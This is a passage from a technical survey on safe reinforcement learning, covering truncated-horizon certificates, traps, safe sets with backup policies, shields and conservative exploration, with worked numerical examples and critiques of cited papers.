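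### A rising minimum and a falling value

Since V^π ≥ V⋆(h) − ε, a certified policy has a guaranteed minimum value for the whole task as well as a maximum loss. This minimum never falls from one stage to the next, because V⋆(h+1) ≥ V⋆(h). Rewards are never negative, so counting the reward of layer h+1 cannot lower the total of the best policy for the first h layers, and the best policy for h+1 layers does at least as well. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, build their analysis on a closely related fact: if the environment works the same way at every step, the best value from a given state never falls as the number of remaining steps grows.

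The policy's actual value can fall, however, as it does in the two-path run with ε = 0.2.

| Stage | Certified path | Best truncated value | Guaranteed minimum | Actual value over all three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | A | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Before switching to the stage-2 policy, an organisation was earning four times the minimum return that the certificate guaranteed. Switching doubles that guaranteed minimum but lowers the organisation's actual return by 0.6 per episode.

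Much larger drops are possible. Suppose that H = 10, and that one path gives a reward of 0.1 at step 1, nothing at step 2 and 1 at each later step, while the other gives 0.2 at step 2 and nothing else. For small ε, the learner must certify the first path at stage 1 and the second at stage 2, so the value drops from 8.1 to 0.2. The full-task bound implies that the drop from stage h to stage h + 1 is at most H − h − 1 + ε, which is 8 + ε here.

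Huang and colleagues write that a certified policy can serve as the cautious part of a mixture strategy and "guarantee the monotonic policy improvement criterion". That criterion allows no new policy to be worse than the last by more than ε. The policy that comes after path A would therefore need a value of at least 1.4, but path B has a value of 1.0. The certificates alone do not guarantee the criterion.

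These guarantees secure a weaker version of the criterion. Over the first h+1 layers, the policy certified at stage h+1 earns at most ε less than any other policy, including its predecessor, so the criterion holds if one counts only the rewards from those layers. It also holds for the whole task when early actions don't affect the later layers and both policies follow the same rule there, because they then earn the same amount in those later layers.

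The learner can compute a lower bound on the policy's value from quantities it already has, without knowing V⋆(h). By the proof in the previous section, the planned value exceeds what the policy earns up to the cut-off by at most Δ + ε/2, so the policy is worth at least its planned value minus (Δ + ε/2). Nothing is random in the two-path problem, so the ε/2 is unnecessary there, and the lower bounds for the three stages are 0.59, 0.98 and 1.58.

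The organisation can also measure the drop by averaging the total reward of the N episodes, but only once the batch is complete. For a three-step task with N = 10,000, this average is within about 0.04 of the policy's true value with 95% probability, so a drop of 0.6 would be easy to detect.

### When a late step can do harm

All of this relies on rewards that are never negative. In medicine, a late complication can do more harm than all the earlier steps did good. Suppose that a tail step can cost up to C, so that its reward lies between −C and 1. The certified policy may then earn as little as −C(H − h) in the tail, while the best policy may still earn H − h. The same derivation now gives

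V⋆ − V^π ≤ (H − h)(1 + C) + ε.

With H = 10, h = 9 and C = 100, the policy can lose 101 + ε, even though only the last step is uncertified. For example, two paths might each give a reward of 1 per step for nine steps, after which one gives 1 and the other gives −100. Both are exactly optimal up to step 9, but their total rewards are 10 and −91.

The harm can matter even when it is uncertain. If the second path leads to the catastrophe in only one episode in ten and otherwise pays 1, it still loses 10.1 on average, which is more than the nine certified steps can bring, since they bring at most 9.

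The guaranteed minimum becomes V⋆(h) − ε − C(H − h). It still never falls, because each new layer lowers the best truncated value by at most C and reduces the penalty by C. But in this example, it is below −899 after stage 1 and below −91 after stage 9. It can become positive only when the learner certifies the last layer.

Rescaling the rewards does not help. Adding C to every reward and dividing by 1 + C puts all rewards between 0 and 1 again, but in the original units the loss bound still contains (H − h)(1 + C). An error of ε on the new scale also equals an error of (1 + C)ε on the old one, so to keep an accuracy of 0.5 with C = 100, the learner must aim for about 0.005 on the new scale. The batch size that Hoeffding's inequality requires grows as 1/ε², so it rises by a factor of about 10,000, ignoring logarithms.

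### Plans that lead into a trap

In the examples so far, the two paths were about equally good before the cut-off. The problem is worse when the harmful path looks clearly better. Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, construct such a case for programs that learn from recorded data and judge policies by their rewards over a shorter stretch of time. At each step, a greedy action gives a reward of 1 and an alternative gives 0. Taking the greedy action even once leads to a penalty of M at the end of the episode.

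With nine choices and a penalty of M = 100, the greedy policy earns 9 before the penalty and is the only optimal policy for those nine steps. Over the whole task it earns −91, whereas a policy that never takes the greedy action earns 0. The loss grows with M, which can be arbitrarily large. More data on the first nine steps would only make the learner more certain of the greedy policy, because that policy is optimal for the truncated problem.

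Exploration bonuses do not reveal the danger either, because the greedy policy can pass the test with a Δ close to zero once the learner has enough data on the early steps.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state that, once reached, makes the learner's regret grow in proportion to time. In her example, one action gives a reward of 1 in every round and the other leads to a state that gives no reward forever. A truncated plan works well against this trap because the loss appears within a step or two, and the learner avoids the bad action once it has the data. The dangerous traps for a truncated plan are those that give high rewards up to the cut-off.

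Kosoy also points out that no algorithm can be sure of avoiding traps in an unknown environment. If a second environment swaps the roles of the two actions in her example, a learner that cannot tell the environments apart will either enter the trap in at least one of them or never get the reward. Most regret bounds therefore assume either that there are no traps or that the task can restart. In her view, the second assumption treats fatal mistakes during training as acceptable.

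Huang and colleagues rely on restarts. Once the learner's plan includes the final layer, it also includes the penalty, and with enough data the learner abandons the greedy action. Restarting helps the learner and the people in later episodes, but not the people whom the stage-9 policy has already led into the trap. It also helps no one if the organisation stops at stage 9 and keeps that policy.

If the learner cannot restart a task, it needs outside information. Kosoy's algorithm delegates an action to an adviser unless it knows the action is safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes a learner that follows a default algorithm but asks for help in unfamiliar situations. A certificate for the first h layers cannot replace such advice, because it contains no information about later layers.

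### Tasks in which the first steps settle more

The full-task bound allows for the worst possible tail. In some tasks the tail matters less.

One such case is a task whose rewards come mostly at the beginning. The largest total reward possible in the tail can then replace the H − h in the bound. Suppose H = 10 and the largest possible reward is 1 at the first step and halves at each step after that. After stage 3, the tail is worth at most 0.25, so the certified policy is within 0.25 + ε of the best for the whole task.

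Discounting produces the same pattern by definition, since a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) gives a cut-off of ln(4V/ε)/(1 − γ) steps, rounded up, where V is the largest possible value. The discounted rewards after that point add up to at most ε/4. For γ = 0.9, V = 10 and ε = 0.5, the cut-off is 44 steps. But discounting does not make late events any less bad for the people affected. A harm of 1,000 just after those 44 steps would still count for 9.7, nearly as much as the most the policy could earn.

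Traps also do no lasting damage if the learner can recover from every state. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, formalise this as recoverability, which roughly means that a learner regains most of the value if it switches to the best policy, however late. They need this assumption to prove that regret grows more slowly than time.

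A version for finite episodes follows from the split into two sources of loss. Suppose the environment works the same way at every step, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and some policy can get from any state to any other in m steps on average. A policy that is in the wrong state at the cut-off can move to the right one and then act as the best policy would have from there. It loses at most m on average, however long the tail is. With m = 2 and 50 steps left, the average loss from arriving in the wrong state is at most 2, instead of up to 50. This bound holds only if the policy acts well after the cut-off, which the random tail actions in the basic algorithm do not ensure. Many medical decisions also violate the assumption that any state can be reached from any other, because some treatments, such as removing an organ, cannot be reversed.

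Zhou and colleagues prove a result that does not require recoverability. It assumes S states, nonnegative rewards, and rewards and transition probabilities that are the same at every step. For an episode of m equal blocks, with m larger than S, dropping the last block lowers the best achievable value by at most a fraction S/m. With two states and 100 steps, for example, dropping the last ten steps lowers the best achievable value by at most a fifth.

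A policy certified for the first 90 steps is then worth at least 80% of the best value, minus ε. If the best value is 5, the policy loses at most 1 + ε, whereas the general bound of 10 + ε is larger than the best value and so guarantees nothing. The two bounds are equal when the best value is 50, and the general one is tighter above that, so the result is most useful when rewards are rare.

The result does not cover tasks like the two-path problem, in which the same action gives different rewards at different steps. Including the time step in the state makes any task uniform over time, as Huang and colleagues do in one of their proofs. But there are then at least H states, so the episode cannot be divided into more blocks than states, and the result no longer applies.

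## How safety can be carried past the cut-off

A plan for the first h steps can lead into a trap because it does not account for the state in which it ends. Researchers who study safe exploration, or how to gather data without causing harm, therefore require every partial plan to end in a state from which the learner already knows how to stay safe. The learner can then plan only a few steps ahead and still avoid harm after the plan ends.

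### Plans that end somewhere safe

The remedy needs a measure of harm separate from the reward. This measure, called a constraint cost, is a number for each step, for example 1 if a dose exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. Some methods require the cost to be zero at every step, while others require the expected total to stay within a budget.

A safe set is a set of harmless states that the learner can stay in forever by following a known policy, called the backup policy. For a drone, these might be the states in which it hovers away from obstacles. A state is recoverable if the learner can get from it to the safe set without harm on the way. Recoverability in this sense concerns only safety, not regaining reward as in Leike and colleagues' use of the term.

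Suppose a car can change its speed, measured in metres per step, by at most 1 per step. It is driving at speed 4 towards a wall 11 metres away. If it keeps that speed for two steps, it covers 8 metres without hitting anything, so it passes a two-step check. But it is then 3 metres from the wall and needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres to stop.

Now the safe set is "standing still", its backup policy is to stay put, and every plan must end in the safe set. The car can drive one more step at speed 4 and then brake, which takes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 metres in total. A second step at speed 4 would raise the total to 14 metres, so no acceptable plan includes it.

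This requirement makes the car safe for ever, although each plan is only five steps long. The proof is by induction:

1. The learner starts with a plan of h steps that causes no harm and ends in the safe set.
2. It takes the first action. The remaining h − 1 steps are harmless and still end in the safe set.
3. It adds one step of the backup policy, which causes no harm and stays in the safe set. The learner again has a harmless plan of h steps that ends in the safe set, so the argument repeats.

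At any time the learner may switch to a better plan, as long as that plan also ends in the safe set. If it finds none, it continues with the old one. When the learner is unsure how the environment works, the plan must be harmless in every environment consistent with its data.

If the constraint cost includes the final penalty in Nidadala and Guthi's trap, a learner under this requirement avoids the greedy action even before it has any data on the penalty, because it has no proof of a safe continuation. For the same reason, it avoids harmless actions for which it has equally little data.

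### The ability to return home

Moldovan and Abbeel, in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed three definitions of safety for a learner that is still exploring. The learner might have to be able to return to its starting point, keep its expected reward above a minimum, or stay within a set of states that an expert has approved. To define such a set for a helicopter, an experienced pilot could list the speeds and angles from which it would land safely with its controls shut off.

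One experiment tested the first definition on a grid of cells with heights from 1 to 5. The agent could descend any cliff but could climb only one level at a time, and it could see only the heights of neighbouring cells. R-max, a standard algorithm that gives unfamiliar moves a large bonus, went down into places it could not leave. The safe version moved only where the known part of the map contained a way back, and it explored the whole region connected to its starting point.

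In a longer paper with the same title, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) allowed for chance. Someone recalls the learner at a random time, and it must then return to its home state. A policy is δ-safe if a single return policy succeeds with probability at least δ, averaged over the environments that the learner considers possible. (Here δ is the probability of success, not of failure.) A way back in each of these environments is not enough, because the learner may not know which to take if it is to the left in one environment and upwards in another.

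Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. The learner plans with the average transition probabilities and subtracts a penalty for its uncertainty about them. Suppose a step leads home with probability either 0.9 or 0.7, both equally plausible, and otherwise leads into a pit. The average chance of return is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.1, which leaves 0.7. If δ is 0.75, the method rejects the step, even though the average chance of return is high enough.

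They also showed that labelling individual states or actions as safe is not generally enough, because safety can depend on how often the learner uses them. If a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing at each crossing, the learner survives 22 crossings with probability 0.80 and 100 crossings with probability 0.37. At δ = 0.8, a policy that crosses 22 times is acceptable but one that crosses 100 times is not, although both take the same action in the same place.

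The method works with any exploration algorithm that relies on bonuses. In experiments on grids of up to 50 by 100 cells, including Martian terrain, it explored better than the standard algorithms, which could get stuck.

According to the survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), later methods aimed to satisfy explicit constraints instead of only preserving a way back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combined the two aims. Its learner starts from a few states known to be safe and visits others only once its data show that they are safe and that it can return from them.

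### Certified safe sets on a known map

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) present the most recent version of this approach in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*. They consider a rover on a finite grid where the result of each move is known exactly. The safety and reward of each cell are unknown, and the rover's measurements of both are noisy. A cell is safe if its safety value is at or above a threshold.

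To certify new cells as safe, the rover needs a few safe cells to start from and a known limit L on how fast the safety value can change with distance.

1. It computes a lower bound on the safety value of a certified cell from the measurements in and around it.
2. It subtracts L times the distance to a new cell. If the result is still at or above the threshold, the new cell is safe.
3. It adds the new cell to the certified set only if it can enter the cell in one move from the set and can later return to the set through safe cells.

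The experiments use L = 0.08, so a lower bound 0.20 above the threshold at one cell is enough to show that all cells within 2.5 units of it are safe.

Theorem 1 in the paper guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never enters an unsafe cell. The proof is again by induction. The starting cells are safe, and each new cell is safe because its value cannot be much lower than that of a cell already in the set. This is consistent with Moldovan and Abbeel's bridge example because moves here are deterministic and a safe cell stays safe however often the rover visits it.

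The rover first explores by heading for cells at the edge of the certified set whose safety value is most uncertain. Once its uncertainty is small enough throughout the set, it switches to collecting reward there. By Theorem 2, its policy is then worse than the best policy within the safe area by at most 2b/(1 − γ), where b is the largest remaining error margin and γ is the discount factor.

This bound can be loose. The rover estimates each cell's value by averaging measurements from nearby cells, so b must exceed L times the averaging radius. In the experiments, L = 0.08, the radius is 1 and γ = 0.99, so the bound is more than 16. If rewards are at most 1, no policy is worth more than 100, so the theorem allows a loss of about a sixth of the maximum.

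Murali and colleagues tested the method on a 40-by-40 grid of real Martian terrain, where a sixth of the cells counted as unsafe because their slopes were steeper than 29°. They compared it with an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that give an error margin with each prediction but slow down as data accumulate.

| | New method | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
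| Time to explore | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time to collect reward | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Mean reward while exploring | 0.561 | 0.556 |
| Mean reward afterwards | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |

They also report 1,979 certified states for the new method and 674 for the earlier one. The grid has only 1,600 cells, of which about 1,333 are safe, so the first figure cannot be a count of distinct cells. Their claim that the method finds nearly three times as many safe states is therefore doubtful, but the reward and running times do not depend on it.

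The absence of violations is encouraging, but the guarantee depends on the value of L. Murali and colleagues took L = 0.08 from an earlier experiment with artificial data and measured safety by the tangent of the slope. If the ground steepens from 25° to 29° over one unit of distance, the tangent changes by 0.088, which exceeds L and breaks the assumption.

### Learning unknown dynamics without restarts

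*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) deals with systems such as a drone in gusty air, where the exact effects of actions are uncertain and the system cannot start again after a crash. The next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus bounded noise. The learner is given the constraints, such as the positions of obstacles, but must learn the function from a single continuous run.

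At any time, its data rule out some candidate functions and leave others open. Two sets of policies follow from this:

- The pessimistic set contains the policies that satisfy every constraint and end in the safe set under all the remaining candidates.
- The optimistic set contains the policies that do so, with a small margin, under at least one remaining candidate.

The learner runs only pessimistic policies. To explore, it picks one that would, under at least one candidate model, take it to a place where its predictions are still poor. If it gets there, it collects useful data. If it ends up far from where that model predicted, it has passed through some other place where its predictions were poor, and it has collected useful data there instead. As data accumulate, the pessimistic set grows and the optimistic set shrinks.

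The theorems assume that the unknown function is smooth, with a known bound on its complexity. They also assume that the learner starts in a known safe set with a backup policy that works under every remaining candidate, and that it can steer between any two states in the set within a limited time. The result about reward also requires the learner to know the dynamics inside the safe set accurately.

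Theorem 1 guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system never violates a constraint, exploration ends after a bounded number of rounds, and by then the learner has in effect certified every truly safe policy that keeps a small margin and is connected to the policies it could certify before. A policy is connected if it can be changed gradually into a certified one without passing through an unsafe policy.

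Exploring everything wastes time if only some of the knowledge matters for the task. The algorithm SageDynX therefore compares the lowest reward the best pessimistic policy could bring with the highest reward any optimistic policy could bring, and stops exploring when the two are close. Theorem 2 guarantees that the resulting policy is near-optimal among the connected safe policies. SageDynX also replans from its current state. It always keeps a safe route back to the safe set but rarely has to take it.

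Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX in simulation on a drone following a heart-shaped path and on a racing car. They compared it with a learner that never updated its model and with one that explored for 500 steps (drone) or 1,000 steps (car) before pursuing the task. Over ten runs of each task, SageDynX's regret was about a tenth of theirs. Computing one sequence of controls for the car took 32 milliseconds on average, fast enough for real-time use.

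The safety guarantee covers all time, but the reward guarantee covers only the length of one plan. A drone could therefore earn nearly as much as possible over the plan but end in a part of the safe set where little reward is left. Lengthening the plan makes learning harder because prediction errors build up. If each step multiplies existing errors by up to 1.2 and adds a new error of 0.01, the predicted position can be off by 0.26 after 10 steps and by nearly 12 after 30. When errors grow this way, the bound on exploration time grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

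### A cautious policy as backup

Some organisations already have a safe but poorly performing policy, perhaps from a simulator or old records. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), uses such a policy as its backup. The constraint limits the expected total cost of an episode, with later costs discounted.

Before each action, the learner adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if it takes the action and then follows the backup policy for the rest of the episode. If the sum is below the budget, it takes the action. Otherwise it switches to the backup policy.

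Suppose the budget is 10 and there is no discounting. The cost so far is 4, and the estimated cost of the proposed action followed by the backup policy is 5. The total of 9 is within the budget, so the learner takes the action. Later, the cost so far is 7 and the estimate for a new proposed action is 3.5. The total of 10.5 would exceed the budget, so the backup policy takes over. This is safe because the learner took its last new action only after checking that the backup policy could finish within the budget.

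The learner trains its new policy in a simulation based on what it has learned so far. A simulated episode ends as soon as the backup policy would take over, and the learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the backup policy would earn from there. The learner therefore learns to avoid triggering the backup when it can safely earn more without it.

Theorem 1 guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode's policy keeps its expected cost within the budget. The guarantee assumes smooth dynamics, random noise of a known type and a backup policy that meets the budget in every environment the learner initially considers possible. A single episode can still exceed the budget, since the limit applies to the expected cost. Theorem 2 bounds the regret relative to the best policy that meets the budget, and this bound grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

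In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the backup policy under slightly wrong dynamics and then let SOOPER learn under the true ones. In all five, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning and matched or outperformed every other algorithm that did so. They also ran it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car stayed within its budget throughout, and the final policy earned about twice as much reward as the backup policy.

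These experiments do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly. The theorem requires error margins that contain the true dynamics, but Wendl and colleagues estimated uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks. They found these estimates reliable on the tasks they tried, which does not prove that the estimates meet the theorem's requirement.

### Checking safety only a limited number of steps ahead

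A safe set or a backup policy can be hard to find. Some methods use neither and check only that nothing goes wrong within a fixed number of steps.

In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) trained controllers for simulated cars and drones and proved them safe for the first K steps. They assume the dynamics are modelled by a known neural network. For each step from 1 to K, software computes a region that contains every state the controller could reach. If none of these regions overlaps the unsafe states, the controller is safe for K steps.

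The software computes regions larger than the true ones because it must include every reachable state, and the excess compounds at each step. If each step made the region 5% too wide, after 50 steps it would be more than 11 times its true width, and the software could report a collision where none is possible.

Wu and colleagues first train the controller over a small number of steps, K, and then increase K. Training for later steps can make the controller less safe at earlier ones, so they store starting states that led to violations or near-violations at any step and keep training on them. They also divide long calculations into shorter segments, and they train separate controllers for groups of starting states where the main controller fails verification.

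The controllers were verified as safe for up to ten times as many steps as those from five existing methods. The proof covers only the first K steps, but in tests from sampled starting states, the controllers remained safe for entire episodes, well beyond K. The growing K resembles Huang and colleagues' growing h, but their learner has to discover the dynamics, and its certificate concerns reward instead of harm.

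*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) trains the dynamics model itself with a growing horizon. The horizon lengthens quickly at first and then more slowly, and training adds a penalty based on the reachable regions to the usual prediction error.

Controller size is another obstacle. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the limit for this kind of verification at hundreds of neurons, while modern motion planners have millions. It therefore leaves the planner unverified and uses a small verified controller to follow the planner's routes.

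A less strict approach is to use a shield, a program that blocks an action if the risk of reaching an unsafe state within the next few steps is too high. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) builds one for a learner that is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities. The learner estimates the probabilities as it explores and updates the shield every 1,000 episodes. By default, the shield uses the worst probabilities that fit the estimates and allows an action only if some continuation keeps the risk at or below 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows the safest action and any that are nearly as safe.

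Brorholt and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the shield looks, with 100 training runs for each setting. The clearest effects appeared in two of their five simulated tasks. In the gravity task, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in. In the crossroads task, it chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. The table gives the results for the final policies.

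| Steps ahead | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 75 | 13.55 | 6.9% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% | 5.12 | 0.0% |

At the crossroads, agents ended 40.1% of their episodes in an unsafe state both with no shield and with one that looked 75 steps ahead. When the shield looked 100 steps ahead, the agent switched to the safe road and no episodes ended in an unsafe state. Someone who tested only up to 75 steps would have concluded that looking further ahead does not help in this task.

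In the gravity task, each increase made the agent safer but less successful. The high rate of unsafe episodes at short settings is compatible with the 5% limit, because the shield doesn't account for the risks the agent has already taken. A 5% risk in every block of six steps compounds to 46% over twelve blocks.

Much of the lost reward came from uncertainty about the probabilities. With a look-ahead of 100 steps, a shield given the true probabilities allowed a reward of 19.86 with 4.5% unsafe episodes, while the learned shield allowed a reward of 8.27 with 4.0% unsafe episodes. The other three tasks showed no clear trend. In one of them, episodes end after 20 steps, so a look-ahead longer than that cannot make a difference.

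The shield also does not fully protect the agent during learning. In 5% of steps, the agent explores by choosing a random action, even if the shield would block it. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted these random actions to those the shield allowed, the agent missed routes with higher rewards in two of the five tasks.

### What the learner must know beforehand

Huang and colleagues' learner can start without any data or any acceptable policy because it can restart after a harmful action. A learner that must avoid harm from the first step cannot rely on restarts. By Kosoy's argument about traps, it has no safe way to learn which of two unfamiliar actions is harmful, so it needs a safe place to start, a cautious policy or an adviser.

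The learner also needs a way to draw conclusions about actions it has not tried. Murali and colleagues, Prajapat and colleagues, and Wendl and colleagues all assume that small changes in the state or action have limited effects. This is reasonable for a vehicle on open ground, but a drug may be harmless up to a certain dose and dangerous just above it. If the assumed limit on change is too low, the learner may certify the dangerous dose as safe. If the limit is high enough to cover such jumps, the learner can certify almost nothing it has not tried.

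Someone must also define harm in advance, because a cost constraint does not rule out a state that is harmless but useless. SOOPER could enter the rewardless state in Kosoy's example without exceeding its budget. A learner that must always be able to return would avoid that state if it lies outside the learner's safe set.

### Safe regions that stay unexplored

A learner that takes only certified steps cannot reach a safe region if every route to it passes through an unsafe one. Suppose a rover starts on a plateau where the best cell brings a reward of 0.5 per step, and a second plateau with a reward of 1 per step lies beyond a steep slope. The rover stays on the first plateau and earns half what it could on the second. Its policy is still near-optimal under Murali and colleagues' theorem, because the comparison includes only policies that remain in the safe and reachable area. Huang and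 colleagues' learner would eventually try the slope, and some rovers would be damaged.

Prajapat and colleagues' guarantee may not cover a good policy even when its whole route is safe. If a drone has a safe policy for passing an obstacle on the left, passing it on the right may be just as safe and much faster. But any gradual change from one route to the other goes through the obstacle, so the two policies are not connected and the guarantee does not cover the second.

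Wendl and colleagues' regret bound has no such restriction and compares the learner with the best policy that meets the budget. Because their constraint limits the total cost, the learner can pass through costly states as long as enough of the budget remains for the backup policy to finish the episode. A smaller budget limits how much it can do this.

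## Which policies are run during learning, and how to limit their losses

A learner that starts afresh with every episode, like Huang and colleagues', needs no safe set or backup policy, but the people it serves while it explores bear the risk. How much they can lose depends on which policies are run, and most of these never receive a certificate.

### Most deployments run uncertified policies

In the example with d = 5, H = 10 and c = 2, Huang and colleagues' Algorithm 1 takes up to 101 deployments, and only ten of them end in a certificate, one per stage. With 10,000 people per deployment, up to 910,000 of the 1,010,000 people get a policy that never passes the test. The other 100,000 get a policy that passes only after it has served them. The learner then plans again for the next stage, so people benefit from a certificate only if the organisation also runs the certified policy alongside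 the exploration or after it.

The uncertified policies favor actions with large bonuses. In the tabular case, with β = 138 as in the earlier example if the constant is 1, the bonus for an action stays above 1 until the learner has tried it about 19,000 times in the same state and layer. The largest possible reward for a step is 1, so for almost two batches of 10,000, an action that gives no reward can rank above a familiar one that gives the maximum.

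An uncertified policy can still perform well. In the earlier four-step example, the policy that failed with Δ = 0.35 has a shortfall of at most 0.35 + 0.46 = 0.81 over the first two layers, given 1,000 episodes, which is within the target of 1. But for policies that reach unexplored states, the same calculation gives a bound larger than H, which is uninformative. In the first stage, nine of a pupil's ten exercises are chosen at random unless the organisation supplies a better rule for choosing them.

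In the reward-free versions, every deployment explores without using the reward. The version that needs only H deployments draws each episode's policy from a set of policies that together reach every direction of the feature space. For H = 10, that is 10 deployments instead of up to 101.

### Mixing a cautious policy with an exploring one

One way to protect most people is to let only a few of them meet the exploring policy. Huang and colleagues sketch this idea in an appendix under the name "Safe DE-RL", where DE-RL stands for deployment-efficient reinforcement learning. The aim is to meet their condition from earlier,

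J(next policy) ≥ J(current policy) − ε,

where J is the value over the whole task. The ε leaves room for exploration, because a policy that visits unfamiliar states may earn less than the current one.

This constraint compares each policy only with the one before it, so small losses can add up. With ε = 0.1 and H = 10, the value could fall from 10 to 0 over 101 deployments without violating the constraint.

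To satisfy the constraint, Huang and colleagues propose Algorithm 7, which works as follows in each deployment:

1. Compute a cautious policy from all the data so far.
2. Compute an exploring policy, for example with Algorithm 1.
3. At the start of each episode, choose the exploring policy with probability α and the cautious one with probability 1 − α, and follow it to the end of the episode.

A cautious, or pessimistic, policy subtracts the bonus from the estimated value of each action instead of adding it. Suppose an established treatment has averaged 0.7 over 400 patients, a new one has averaged 0.9 over four, and the bonus is 1/√n after n patients. The optimistic values are 0.75 for the established treatment and 1.4 for the new one, so the exploring policy gives the new treatment. The pessimistic values are 0.65 and 0.4, so the cautious policy gives the established treatment.

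Mixing loses at most αH per episode on average. The mixture's value is (1 − α) times the value of the cautious policy plus α times the value of the exploring one, so the loss is largest when the cautious policy earns H and the exploring one earns nothing. With H = 10 and α = 0.01, the average loss is at most 0.1.

Running the exploring policy in only a fraction α of episodes requires a larger batch. Algorithm 1 needs N episodes of that policy per deployment, so the organisation must run about N/α episodes in total, which is 100 times as many when α = 0.01. If N is 10,000, each deployment then takes a million episodes. A website with a million users a month can finish that in a month, but a hospital group that treats 10,000 patients a month would need more than eight years.

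The learner must draw the policy once per episode. If it drew a new one at every step, only one episode in ten billion would follow the exploring policy for the first five steps, and the learner would hardly ever reach the states that policy was meant to explore.

### Safe on average is not safe in each episode

Mixing in the cautious policy does not change the number of exploratory episodes. In the example, 10,000 people per deployment still go through a fully exploratory episode. The average improves because it now includes another 990,000 people who face no exploration.

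The difference matters most when exploration can do serious harm. Suppose the cautious policy earns a total reward of 10, and the exploring policy leads to a late complication that brings its total to −91. With α = 0.01, the mixture loses an average of 1.01 per episode relative to the cautious policy, because one person in a hundred loses 101 and the other ninety-nine lose nothing.

A bound on losses can apply to the running total over many policies, to the expected reward of each policy, or to the outcome for each person. Algorithm 7 aims at the expected reward of each policy, if we count its mixture as a single policy. The mixture uses a coin flip to decide whether a person is assigned to the exploring policy. Before the flip, that person faces an acceptable gamble, but they have no protection once they are assigned to the exploring policy.

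### Keeping the best policy measured so far

Algorithm 7 also depends on its cautious policy not getting worse from one deployment to the next. Huang and colleagues suggest using the certified policy of the latest stage, but that policy's value over the whole task can fall when the stage changes, as in the two-path problem.

As a simple fix, the organisation can use the treatment already in place as its first cautious policy, record the average total reward of every policy it runs, and always use the one with the highest average as its cautious policy from then on.

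With large batches, the averages are accurate enough for this. For H = 10, N = 10,000 and 101 deployments, all the averages are simultaneously within about 0.20 of their true values with 95% probability, by Hoeffding's inequality. The policy with the highest average is then at most 0.41 worse than the best policy run so far. This margin does not build up over deployments, because the comparison is always with the best policy so far, not the previous one.

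Mixing can add up to another 0.1 to the loss when α = 0.01. Each mixture is therefore at most 0.51 worse than the one before it, so the sequence meets Huang and colleagues' constraint for ε = 0.51. Larger batches reduce the 0.41, and a smaller α reduces the 0.1.

In the two-path problem, the learner measures a value of 1.6 for path A in its first deployment and 1.0 for path B in its second. A remains the cautious policy from then on. When B is certified for the first two steps, the learner still runs it in only the exploratory 1% of episodes, so the mixture's value is 0.99 × 1.6 + 0.01 × 1.0 = 1.594.

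The measurement covers the policy exactly as it ran, including any random actions in the tail, so the organisation has to measure again if it later replaces the tail. The highest average is also not guaranteed to be close to the best possible value. The certificates provide that guarantee, so it makes sense to keep both records.

### Saving up for exploration

An organisation that already has an acceptable treatment may care less about steady improvement than about never doing much worse than that treatment. Garcelon and colleagues' conservative exploration, described earlier, requires that the learner's cumulative performance never fall much below that of the existing treatment.

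Before each episode, the learner computes an optimistic policy and a pessimistic estimate of that policy's value. It adds this estimate to the estimates for the earlier exploratory policies and to the known value of the episodes in which it ran the baseline. If the sum meets the requirement, the learner runs the optimistic policy. Otherwise, it runs the baseline.

Each baseline episode adds to a budget for losses, and exploratory episodes use it up. If the organisation will give up 10% of the baseline's value, the learner must run nine baseline episodes for each episode of a policy that might earn nothing, as in the earlier example. Once the learner can guarantee that its exploratory policy earns 60% of the baseline's value, it needs only three baseline episodes for each exploratory one, and at 90% it needs none.

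With large batches, this scheme would use the baseline for nine months and then treat 10,000 people in the tenth month under a policy with no guarantee. The running total would stay acceptable throughout, but that would not protect the people treated in the tenth month.

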